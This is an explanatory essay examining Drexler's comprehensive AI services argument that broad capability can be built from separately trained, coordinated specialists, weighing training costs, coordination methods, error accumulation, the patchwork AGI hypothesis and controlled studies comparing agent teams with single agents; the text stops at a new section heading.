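# Building broad AI capabilities from coordinated narrow systems, and whether training them separately avoids learning bottlenecks

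## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

There are two ways to build an AI system with broad capabilities, such as writing software, reading contracts and planning chemistry experiments. Developers can train a single model, called a generalist, on all of this work at once, or they can train several specialists, each mainly on one domain or kind of task, and combine them. Most well-known AI products of the 2020s rely on generalists. The idea of building broad capability from narrower parts is older, and in 2026 it has a new use in language model training, where developers train specialists separately and then combine them into one general model.

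In one bullet of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report of about 200 pages, K. Eric Drexler, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave an early argument for training the parts separately. He reasoned that broad capabilities "can often be composed" from narrower ones that work together. Loosely coupled training of the parts, carried out in parallel, therefore "may be effective in avoiding potential bottlenecks" that would slow down the learning of a broad task as a whole. "Loosely coupled" here means that the processes exchange information rarely or never.

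Drexler's hedges limit what he is claiming. "Can often" allows for some broad capabilities that cannot be assembled from parts, so a single counterexample does not refute the claim. "May be effective" means only that the possibility is worth taking seriously. He calls the bottlenecks "potential" and does not list them.

### Where the inference comes from

The bullet is part of an argument about hardware in Section 40 of the report, where Drexler asks whether a machine performing 10^15 operations per second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, exceeds the basic functional capacity of the human brain. He takes narrow tasks that both perform and compares the share of the machine each task uses with the share of the brain it uses. For example, Baidu's Deep Speech 2 transcribed speech in real time using about a millionth of such a machine's capacity. If the equivalent work takes a thousandth of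 the brain's activity, the machine has a thousand times the brain's capacity. His ratios for several tasks fall between 10 and 1,000.

That estimate covers only running a finished system, and low running costs matter little if nobody can afford the training. Drexler puts training time on the same machine at hours for image and speech recognition and weeks for translation. In section 40.5, he gives three reasons why the larger training costs of broader tasks need not be prohibitive. Developers can apply more computing power to the narrow tasks, split up the learning (the bullet at issue here), and spread the cost over any number of copies of the finished system. He adds that the comparison concerns learning speed and throughput, and leaves aside qualitative weaknesses such as limited generalization and the need for enormous amounts of data. In its original context, then, the inference is about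 the time and cost of learning, and doesn't address whether separately trained specialists would be as good as a generalist.

The rest of the report makes the wider argument and sets out a model that Drexler called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within set limits on its results, resources and time. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can produce one for a task that no existing service handles. Drexler therefore treated the whole collection as a form of general intelligence that doesn't require a single agent able to do everything. In workshop slides titled *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) wrote that the "C" in CAIS "does the work" of the "G" in AGI, artificial general intelligence.

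All this predates the modern language model. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after the report came out. Drexler (2023), in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, wrote that he "had envisioned specialized systems providing specialized services", whereas language models showed that one general technology could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler (2025), in *Orchestrating Intelligence*, conceded more bluntly that he had "no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs", but maintained that the broader picture is still right. He now supports it with an argument from the cost of training very large models.

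### The inference in four steps

Put together from the bullet and the sections behind it, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Broad work can often be composed from narrower competences, with some component coordinating them.
2. Many bodies of knowledge depend little on one another.
3. Separate learners can therefore acquire them in parallel, with little contact between the training processes.
4. Learning them this way may avoid bottlenecks that would hold back a single learner of the whole.

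The bullet itself jumps from composition straight to the avoidance of bottlenecks. The steps between come from section 38, where Drexler points to human professions. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations separately and at the same time, and this works, he says, because "many blocks of specialized knowledge have little mutual dependence". Whoever runs a chemical plant must coordinate such specialists, but needs only a little of what each of them knows. (Section 39 adds a scheme for matching tasks to services.)

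The claims of composition and independence could each be true without the other. Specialists might coordinate well even if each first needed the same long general education. Two bodies of knowledge might also be easy to learn separately but hard to use together. For example, an excellent chemist and an excellent accountant might still fail at a job that needs both skills in the same step.

Drexler's example in section 17 shows how composition and independence can conflict. A system that learns only from roads would seldom meet a child running after a ball, which is common on playgrounds, so it would do better to draw on a model of human behavior learned elsewhere. This supports composition but makes independence harder to defend, because driving depends on knowledge from well outside driving. Drexler advises developers to train components in depth and for use across many tasks, "not within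 the confines of a particular application". That is sensible, but it means the divisions between specialists need not match the divisions between jobs, so developers have to work out where to make them.

Shah doubted the composition step, observing that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end (on the whole task, from raw input to final output) had overtaken more structured designs. He agreed that structured systems tend to arrive sooner and need less computation, but he expected a single general agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

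The move from independence to parallel learning raises a different problem, duplicated effort. Suppose that each of *k* domains requires some common groundwork, which costs *s* dollars, and some learning of its own, which costs *d*. Training every learner from scratch costs *k*(*s* + *d*), while sharing the groundwork costs *s* + *kd*. If *s* is close to zero, as a strong reading of independence implies, separate training costs almost no more than sharing. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, argues in effect that *s* accounts for most of the cost. His made-up figures compare $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch with $999 billion for a general model plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For ten tasks, the totals are $10 trillion and $1.009 trillion.

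Barnett's point still allows specialists to learn in parallel, but it implies that they should separate later in training. Developers can train one model on the common groundwork and start every specialist from that partly trained model, known as a shared checkpoint. If he is right, it would not make sense to train each service from scratch, which is how he had read Drexler's 2019 account, though he allows that Drexler may not have intended this.

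Whether separate training avoids a bottleneck depends on what the bottleneck is. If it is time, separate learners working in parallel finish sooner than one learner working through the domains in turn. But a single large generalist can get some of the same speedup by using many processors at once, and Drexler himself cites a study finding that training makes efficient use of more parallel hardware as tasks grow more complex. Developers in 2026 often have a different bottleneck in mind. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), on a small language model, favors training specialists separately partly because joint training "must reconcile potentially competing updates". Understanding how updates can compete requires knowing how a model learns.

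### How a model learns

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Its *parameters*, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and each sets the strength of a connection between two nodes of the network. Everything a model has learned is stored in its parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of them or more.

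Training adjusts these numbers by *gradient updates*. An algorithm measures the model's error on a batch of examples, works out which way to change each parameter to reduce that error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the error, ∇L is its slope, and η sets the size of the step.

*Pretraining* is the first and usually the largest round of such updates. Developers train the model on billions or trillions of varied examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

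*Fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as radiological images. It takes far less computation than pretraining because the model already has most of what it needs.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalizes bad ones. The reward can come from human judgments or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is right. The training process then updates the model to make the rewarded behavior more likely.

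*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates its own answers and the teacher corrects them at each step. Several teachers, each from a different field, can train one student.

A *mixture-of-experts model* contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that learns to select a few of them for each piece of input. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for any one piece of input. Developers usually train the experts and the router together as one network.

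Joint training uses examples from every domain to update the same parameters. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) expresses the objective of joint reinforcement learning as a weighted sum, α₁J₁ + α₂J₂ + …, where each J is the expected reward in one domain and each α is that domain's weight. A specialist is trained to maximize only one J. Learning one domain helps with another when both require similar changes to the parameters, which is called transfer. When they require opposite changes, the update is a compromise, and improving performance in one domain can reduce it in the other, which is called interference. Training a specialist with its own parameters avoids interference but also gives up transfer.

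### Four arrangements

The systems relevant to Drexler's inference can be classified by whether developers train for the different domains together or separately, and by whether they deploy one model or many.

| | Deployed as one model | Deployed as many |
|---|---|---|
| Trained together | The ordinary generalist | A team of copies of one generalist, each with its own role |
| Trained apart | Specialists consolidated into one model of ordinary size | Separate services: specialists that keep their own parameters, with a coordinator dividing the work |

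The 2019 report is mostly about separate services. Real systems do not always fit into one category. Specialists that start from a shared checkpoint have most of their training in common and are trained separately only at the end. A system that uses a router to join specialists with separate parameters looks like a single model from outside, although its internal structure resembles several models.

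Evidence about one cell is easily misapplied to another, for example when a system is a team of copies of one model. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay, Drexler writes that compound, multi-component AI systems "have become dominant". That supports the case for composition but is little evidence either way about separate learning, because a developer can build such a system by giving several copies of one generalist different instructions, and the copies then share everything they learned in training. Barnett and a critic argued over this in the comments on Barnett's post. The critic held that millions of identical copies of GPT-4 amount to only a handful of AIs in the sense that matters. Barnett agreed that the sameness of the copies counts against Drexler's model, but maintained that GPT-4 was still a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described.

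A mixture-of-experts translation system that Drexler cites in section 38 could be misread in a similar way. A managing component chose among thousands of experts, which came to specialize in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training without anyone assigning them. Because this division of labor arose inside a single jointly trained network, the example belongs with the ordinary generalist and shows that specialization can arise without separate training.

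Training specialists separately and then consolidating them into one model looks closer to what Drexler proposed. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model distilled from twelve specialists in fields from mathematics to search and safety. *REGEN* (2026) presents this "divide-and-conquer" training as an answer to the "bottlenecks" of building one reinforcement-learning setup for all domains. Such cases support little more than parallel learning after a common start. MNN-Pocket's four specialists were all trained from one base model, and its developers consolidated them using batches that mixed the domains, so every update again changed shared parameters. A consolidated model also has no separate specialists to coordinate when it is in use, so its success cannot show that coordination works.

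Failures can mislead in the same way. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes specialists in mathematics and programming that are each far ahead in their own domain and far behind in the other. If a user wants both skills in one model, consolidation has to fix that weakness. If the specialists stay separate, the weakness hardly matters as long as the coordinator sends each task to the right one and no task needs both skills at once.

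Even a direct comparison of joint and separate training can mislead if the methods differ in other ways. The study of consolidation after reinforcement learning compares specialists, distilled students and jointly trained models, and it distinguishes teachers that began from the student's own starting parameters from outside teachers, which may be larger. If a student of a larger outside model beats a jointly trained one, the teacher's size may explain the whole gain. Differences in compute can be just as misleading, since a dozen specialists and the distillation that follows may together have used far more than the generalist they outperform. Only an equal-compute comparison, which gives each method the same amount, can show whether separate training itself caused the gain.

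## How narrow systems are coordinated to do broad work

Drexler's inference begins with the claim that some component can coordinate narrow systems well enough to do broad work. If only a generalist can coordinate them, developers still have to train a generalist, and training the narrow systems separately avoids less of the difficulty than it appears to.

### From task to result

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a simple case in which an orchestrator, Agent A, has to produce a financial report. Agent A sends Agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and Agent D runs code on those figures to look for trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

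Agent A starts by splitting the task. It has to identify that the report needs filings, figures and an analysis, and that the analysis must wait for the figures. It also has to choose how large to make the pieces. Small pieces are easier to complete and check, but every extra piece adds a handover where something can go wrong.

Agent A then matches each piece to a system that can do it, so it needs a fairly accurate idea of what the other systems are good at. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that a coordinator must also judge its own abilities, because it may do better to keep a piece for itself. Current models tend to be overconfident, so these judgments are often poor. A very capable coordinator can also overestimate the system it is instructing and send a request that leaves too much out.

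Each system also needs enough context to do its piece. Agent C has to know which company and year the report covers, and whether "revenue" means the whole group or one division. If Agent A passes on everything it knows, it gives the specialist too much irrelevant material and may spread confidential information. Providing the right context is harder in long chains of delegation. When A instructs B and B instructs C, a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain because each agent tends to carry out any request that looks acceptable.

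How well the coordinator can check results depends on the task. In the delegation framework, code and mathematical proofs are easy to check because a program can verify them. Open-ended research is hard to check, so it needs either a worker the coordinator can trust or expensive review. Checks matter most before irreversible steps, such as making a financial trade or sending an email.

Finally, Agent A combines the other agents' results, and the combination can be wrong even if each agent did its own job correctly. For example, if Agent C reports revenue in thousands of dollars and Agent D's code treats the figures as millions, the analysis will be off by a factor of a thousand. To catch such errors, Agent A needs to consider the whole task, as it did when splitting it.

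### Services as tiles

In section 39 of the 2019 report, Drexler proposed a general method for the matching step. He pictures all possible tasks as points in a space where similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of that space, like a tile on a floor. A service that translates between fifty languages covers a larger region than one that translates only French patents, and an uncovered region is a group of tasks that no existing service can do.

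Neural networks already arrange things in spaces like this. A network can turn an image, a sentence or a product into a *vector embedding*, a list of tens to thousands of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. A common measure of the nearness of a task vector *t* and a service vector *s* is cosine similarity, cos(*t*, *s*) = *t*·*s* / (|*t*||*s*|). It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, and it is close to 0 for two random directions in a space with many dimensions. In a made-up two-dimensional example, a task at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 to a service at (0.6, 0.8) and of 0 to a service at (−0.6, 0.8), so the coordinator would choose the first service.

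For this to work, training has to place tasks and services in the same space, with each service near the tasks it does well. Drexler suggests that the vectors could encode the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output, and constraints such as speed or safety. Searching such a space is fast. He cites an algorithm, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that finds the 100 nearest neighbors among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds.

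Tasks that no existing service covers go to the services that develop new ones, which Drexler thinks of as a second layer of larger tiles under the first. A system that can learn new tasks on demand can handle a wide range of them, but the first use is slow because it has to gather data and train. Under that he puts automated AI research, a still broader layer that takes more resources and can search for new architectures, training methods and data. If an existing service nearly fits the task, it may only need fine-tuning.

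The tile picture explains how tasks are matched to services better than it explains how broad tasks are split into narrow ones. The question of why some patients respond to a drug and others don't isn't close to any single narrow service, so something has to break it into smaller questions that are. Drexler expects high-level services to do this by delegating to narrower ones. In the tile picture, a service that plans this way is itself a very large tile.

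A service can also be near a task in the space without being good at it, because nearness measures resemblance. For example, two tax questions may have almost the same wording but fall under the laws of different countries. Drexler proposes arranging the space so that distance predicts performance. That requires records of how well many services did on many tasks, and a newly built service has none.

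### Biomni

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* cites Biomni, a biomedical research agent from Stanford University, as an example of orchestration. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a language model access to 150 specialized tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. To decide what to include, they had a language model read 100 recent papers in each of 25 fields of biology and list the tasks, software and databases the research relied on. Human scientists then built the tools with help from coding agents, and each tool had to pass a test case. The team left out anything the model could do with a few lines of its own code.

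When a scientist asks Biomni a question, a separate language model first picks out the resources that look relevant, so that the main model doesn't have to read the descriptions of all of them. The main model writes a numbered plan and carries out each step by writing and running code. It reads the output, revises the plan if necessary and continues. Because every step is code, the result of a database query can go straight into a statistics package or a specialized tool, even if nobody designed the two to work together. Biomni finds resources by having a language model read their descriptions, whereas Drexler suggested using distances between vectors. He also wrote that the tile picture would remain useful even if another matching method proved better.

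In one case study, a scientist asked Biomni how genes are regulated in the developing human skeleton, using data from about 336,000 cell nuclei. Biomni ran a ten-stage analysis in just over five hours. The work included inferring which genes control which others, discarding links that conflicted with data on which DNA was accessible, comparing cell types and writing a report. When variable names didn't match, Biomni debugged its code on a smaller sample of the data. The scientist had given it detailed instructions, so the run is better evidence that Biomni can carry out a plan than that it can devise one.

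Huang and colleagues also tested Biomni on eight kinds of research task, including diagnosing rare diseases and finding new uses for existing drugs. On average, it did 402% better than its underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working without tools. It did 43% better than an agent that could call functions and run code, and 20% better than a version of itself without code-based planning. The drop from 402% to 43% suggests that much of the gain came from letting the model call functions and run code, and a smaller share came from Biomni's particular tools and how it coordinates them.

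Another case study shows how hard checking can be. Biomni analyzed temperature readings taken around meals from 30 people and reported an average rise of 2.19°C after eating, with individual values as high as 15.56°C. Eating doesn't warm anyone by 15°C, and because the sensors measured skin temperature, sunlight, a hot shower or a faulty reading is a more likely explanation. The paper nonetheless presents the result as a finding. An expert in physiology would have questioned it, but all ten steps of the analysis ran, so the problem would not show up in a check for code failures alone. Laboratory work allows a firmer test. A scientist followed Biomni's protocol for inserting a piece of genetic material into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and then sequenced two of the resulting bacterial colonies, both of which matched the design.

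According to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026), more than 15,000 scientists gave Biomni 100,000 workflows in its first nine months. They can review its plan and step in at any point, so people still do some of the coordinating. In Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026), Huang and his colleague Jure Leskovec say that choosing which line of research to pursue is a matter for human judgment, and Huang adds that it always will be.

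Biomni only partly supports Drexler's inference. It supports the claim that a language model can coordinate many narrow systems, but it is weak evidence about coordinating many separately trained learners, because most of its parts are ordinary software and databases that people wrote or compiled, and only a few contain trained models. It also doesn't show whether this arrangement is the best one. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI agents for diagnosing disease from tissue, calls the combination of a general reasoning layer with specialist tools "a design hypothesis rather than a demonstrated optimum" and recommends testing it against matched specialist systems.

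### How errors accumulate

Long chains of steps are fragile. Suppose a job has ten stages that each succeed 95% of the time, and the job fails if any stage fails. The chance that the whole job succeeds is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

If each stage also has a checker that catches 90% of failures and allows one retry, the stage can succeed in two ways. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.95. The probability that it fails, the checker catches the failure, and the retry succeeds is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.04275. Each stage therefore succeeds with probability 0.99275, and all ten stages succeed with probability 0.99275^10, or about 93%.

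This assumes that errors are independent, so that a failure at one point doesn't change the odds anywhere else. It also assumes no false alarms, meaning that the checker never rejects good work. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives quite different results:

| Change to the checked job | Chance that all ten stages succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| The checker catches only half of failures | 77% |
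| A retry works only half the time | 76% |
| A retry always repeats the original mistake | 60% |
| The checker rejects 10% of good work, and the system keeps the second attempt regardless | 89% |
| The checker rejects 10% of good work, and a second rejection ends the job | 77% |

Language models often break the assumption that errors are independent. A model that misreads an instruction will probably misread it again on the retry, and a checker built on the same model may make the same mistake. Using a different model as the checker helps only if the two models make different mistakes, which is one practical argument for specialists with different training.

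Dependence between stages can also increase the share of jobs that succeed. If failures cluster in a few very hard jobs, more of the other jobs finish without a failure. In the extreme case where all ten stages succeed or fail together, 95% of jobs succeed without any checker.

Even at 93% success, about seven in ten of the remaining failures are mistakes that the checker missed, so the system delivers a wrong result without warning the user. The calculation also assumes that the coordinator chose the right plan. If it does so only 80% of the time, overall success falls to about 74%, and checking within the stages can't fix a wrong plan.

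Systems can be much more reliable when the plan is correct and the steps are very small. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which requires 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model handled one move and received only the information needed for it. The system sampled several answers for every move and accepted the first to lead every other answer by *k* votes. If a call is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong calls give the same answer, the winning answer is right with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). For *p* = 0.99, applying this formula to every move gives about a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle when *k* is 3 and about 99% when *k* is 4.

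Voting fails if most of the calls make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues reduced that risk by throwing out answers with warning signs such as a broken format, because badly formatted answers often contain reasoning errors too. Their system made no errors in over a million steps, and it didn't need the most advanced models.

The experiment is limited evidence about broad work because the puzzle has a known solution method, which let the researchers specify every step in advance. They leave open how to discover good decompositions automatically. The workers in a run were also calls to the same model with different inputs, so the result is evidence for combining narrow workers but not for training them separately.

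### Does the coordinator have to be a generalist?

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) accepted that AI services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman general system. But he doubted that services could remain competitive with such a system once it existed. He argued that combining modules for a new task is itself difficult and requires a broad understanding of the world.

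He also saw a tradeoff in how capable to make each service, since weaker services are easier to make safe individually but harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. The reliability example shows one reason they are harder to combine. Weaker services need a job divided into smaller pieces, which means more stages. With a hundred stages instead of ten, the checked job succeeds only 48% of the time, unless the smaller stages are also more reliable. They were more reliable in the Towers of Hanoi, but somebody had already divided that task.

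Ngo's own example was the post he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding those ideas, or how a service that did understand them would pass its understanding to another that wrote essays. (He also argued that interfaces designed by people would lose out to learned ones, an objection close to Shah's point about end-to-end training.)

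In the comments on the post, Shah replied that broad understanding is compatible with services, citing Drexler's example of a translator that may need to know about medicine, law and football but only translates. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would also describe the coordinator as a set of bounded services, and Shah said he would make that argument himself. They largely agreed that the main question was how well complex tasks can be decomposed.

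Shah's translation example is a good answer to a worry about safety, because it shows that a system can know a lot and still have a limited job. It gives less support to the claim that training systems separately avoids learning bottlenecks, because a narrow job can still require broad training, as it does for a translator that has to learn about medicine, law and football.

A coordinator composed of several services is more promising. One service can draft the plan, another can choose the tools, and a third can check the results. A fixed program can pass messages between them, so they don't need another coordinator above them. In Biomni, which is partly built this way, one model chooses tools, another plans, and a software loop runs the code. However, both models are general language models, so Biomni shows that developers can split up the coordinator's work, but not that narrow learners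 can do the resulting parts.

Drexler gave a different reply in *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), where he wrote that "generality itself becomes a specialty". Large models would interpret requests, track context and handle high-level reasoning, while smaller models supplied depth in particular fields. A large model coordinating the others would have to send them the right queries, but it wouldn't need to contain all the answers itself. Developers could limit its knowledge by filtering its training data, then give it selective access to outside sources.

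The coordinator will probably still be a general learner, at least with current methods. Asking a chemist the right question takes some chemistry, so coordinating every field takes some knowledge of each. That doesn't mean the coordinator must match the specialists in their own fields. A hospital administrator can run a surgical department without being able to operate, but would struggle without knowing what surgeons do.

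*S1-NexusAgent* (2026), a framework for coordinating scientific research, offers a rough measure of how much the central model matters. On a benchmark from Biomni's developers, the framework scored 76.07 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet at its center and 33.63 with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. The gap reflects more than coordination, because the central model also writes the code and interprets the results. Biomni-R0-8B, a model of about the same size as Qwen3-8B but tuned for biomedical research, scored 58.8, though in a different framework. A small coordinator can evidently become a specialist, as Drexler suggests, but this one also began as a general language model.

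The concession limits how much time separate training can save. Suppose that broad training takes six months and that reaching expert level takes one more month in each of ten fields. A single learner that studies the fields one after another needs 16 months, while ten specialists that branch off after the broad training need seven. The nine months saved all come from the last stage, so any bottleneck in the broad training remains.

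### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and their co-authors take the case for composition further with their patchwork AGI hypothesis, which suggests that AGI may first appear as a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They define AGI as a general-purpose system that can do any task humans routinely do. Most discussion assumes that it will arrive as a single model.

They expect economics to drive this. The most advanced models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will often buy cheaper specialized agents. Shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent let these agents find and use one another's skills and tools. As the network grows, it can handle more kinds of work, and a better orchestrator could then suddenly expand what it can do. The network might not need a central orchestrator if agents can buy skills from each other directly.

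A network of narrow systems could become a patchwork AGI without anyone noticing. The paper proposes watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, but says there may be no clear moment when one appears. It also notes that including people arguably makes the idea trivial, since a network that can ask human experts for help can already do almost anything. In the paper's view, such a network would still count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI, as long as the agents set the objectives and the people did only narrow jobs.

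The financial report from the start of this section shows what I take to be the weakest point in the hypothesis.

 

Agents B, C and D differ in the tools they can use: one has search, one has a document parser, and one can run code. If Agent A had all three tools, it could probably write the report alone. The "capability that no individual agent holds" would then come from how the tools were divided among the agents, and the example would show nothing about combining different learned skills. The agents in such a collective may even be copies of a single base model, according to the paper.

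Defenders of the hypothesis can answer that one agent with every tool may cost more to run, or may not have room in its context window for all the material it needs. Those are good reasons to divide the work, but they concern running a system more than training it. Tomašev and colleagues say that a collective can bypass the bottlenecks of a single architecture. They list limited context windows, specialized training data and restricted access to tools, but only the training data limits learning.

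*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, makes a similar case for how groups of AGI agents might become superintelligent. It attributes the collective intelligence of human organizations mainly to parallel work and to the diversity that comes from specialization. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but the paper treats it as an open question whether they can also produce the benefits of diversity, perhaps through different instructions.

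### General intelligence as a collection of skills

A philosophical version of the argument holds that general intelligence was never a single thing. In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) proposes that an AGI could be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialized modules with no shared principles and only weak links between them. He is responding to David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who argue that intelligence means doing "more with less". Their example is the inverse-square law, a single idea that applies to gravity, electric charge and sound. On their view, a huge collection of separate calculators would have many capabilities but no intelligence.

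Kilov answers that this standard would exclude most human thinking. Human expertise is often narrow. Skill in one surgical procedure carries over poorly even to closely related ones, and neurologists do badly at diagnosing heart cases. Radiologists, who search images for a living, are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowd. Chess experts lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Kilov concludes that experts usually succeed because they have stored a huge number of specific patterns. He argues that if this counts as intelligence in people, it should also count in machines.

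Kilov grants that some people do transfer ideas between fields, and accepts the inverse-square law as a real example. The more serious difficulty for his view is that people with narrow skills can still be broad learners. A surgeon who performs one operation well and another badly can usually learn the second by drawing on language, anatomy and years of general education. The modules in Kilov's archipelago have no such shared background. When no existing module can do a task, the archipelago needs something like Drexler's service for building services, which must itself be good at learning new things.

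The coordinator in a system of specialists has to notice when an idea from one area fits a problem in another, and one of Kilov's own examples suggests that this is the difficult part. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumor with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. Some participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. When the researchers presented the story as part of a memory task and didn't say it was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found the solution. In another experiment, where the researchers told participants to use the story as a hint, all of them found it. Most people could apply the idea when told it was relevant, but few noticed this themselves.

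## Teams of models compared with a single model

A coordinated team of models is worth building only if it beats the simpler option of a single agent, which is one model that does the whole task alone and calls tools when it needs them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two under controlled conditions. In almost all of them, the team consists of copies of one generalist model, or of larger and smaller models from the same family, so the studies test coordination but hardly test the effect of training models separately.

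### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, benchmark and system design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks on which an agent has to act, observe the result and adjust. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, several agents attempt the task separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate each other. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

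Kim and colleagues gave every design the same prompts, tools and maximum total number of reasoning steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than a single agent. The table lists the benchmarks in order of the single agent's average score. The changes are relative, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as +81%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9% | Independent, −35% |
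| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | Independent, +2% | Centralized, −19% |
| Finance-Agent (junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | Centralized, +81% | Independent, +57% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2% | Independent, −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39% | Independent, −70% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +6% | Independent, −11% |

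Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all benchmarks and team designs, with large gains in some cases and large losses in others. The agents' logs show some of the reasons. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall. A centralized team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

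Financial analysis is easier to divide among agents. One can study regulation and news while another reads company filings and a third assesses operations, all without waiting for each other. A single agent doing the same work in sequence covered less material. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have almost the same score on the study's measure of complexity (0.41 and 0.42). Whether each step depends on the one before matters more.

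Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of mistakes. They are based on the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes) in the agents' logs. The difference in failed tasks is far smaller. Independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Oddly, independent teams have the highest figure for coordination failures, even though their members never communicate.

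Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. Before coordination, 16–25% of cases involved agents failing to use facts they had already established, compared with 8% in centralized teams, where the orchestrator combines the results. But more elaborate coordination introduced other failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, which affected 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams and 1.8% in centralized ones.

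### The 45% crossing

Kim and colleagues conclude that coordination stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination remains. The journal version of the study, published in 2026, is titled *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

The threshold comes from a regression fitted to all 260 results. Leaving out its other terms, the effect of adding agents is

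*N* × (0.040 − 0.236*P*),

where *N* increases with the number of agents and *P* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The bracket equals zero when *P* = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Above that point, adding agents lowers the predicted score.

The 0.040 estimate is too uncertain to support such a precise conclusion. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true value could easily be zero. Across that interval, with 0.236 held fixed, the crossing could fall anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The 0.236 estimate is also less certain than it looks, because the 260 results come from only six benchmarks and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for that.

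Two related findings hold after the same correction. Unsurprisingly, every kind of system tends to do better on tasks where single agents do well, but designs with high error amplification lose more performance on those tasks. The second finding fits the idea that strong agents gain less from teams, but it doesn't identify a threshold.

Some benchmark averages don't fit the 45% threshold. Single agents score well above it on Workbench, yet decentralized teams still improved on them. On Terminal-Bench, single agents score well below it, but centralized teams did much worse. The threshold worked better as a rule of thumb for 16 pairings of a model with one of the two programming benchmarks, where it correctly predicted 15 times whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. However, each pairing had only 20 tasks, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 20 percentage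 points either way.

### A test with simulated customers

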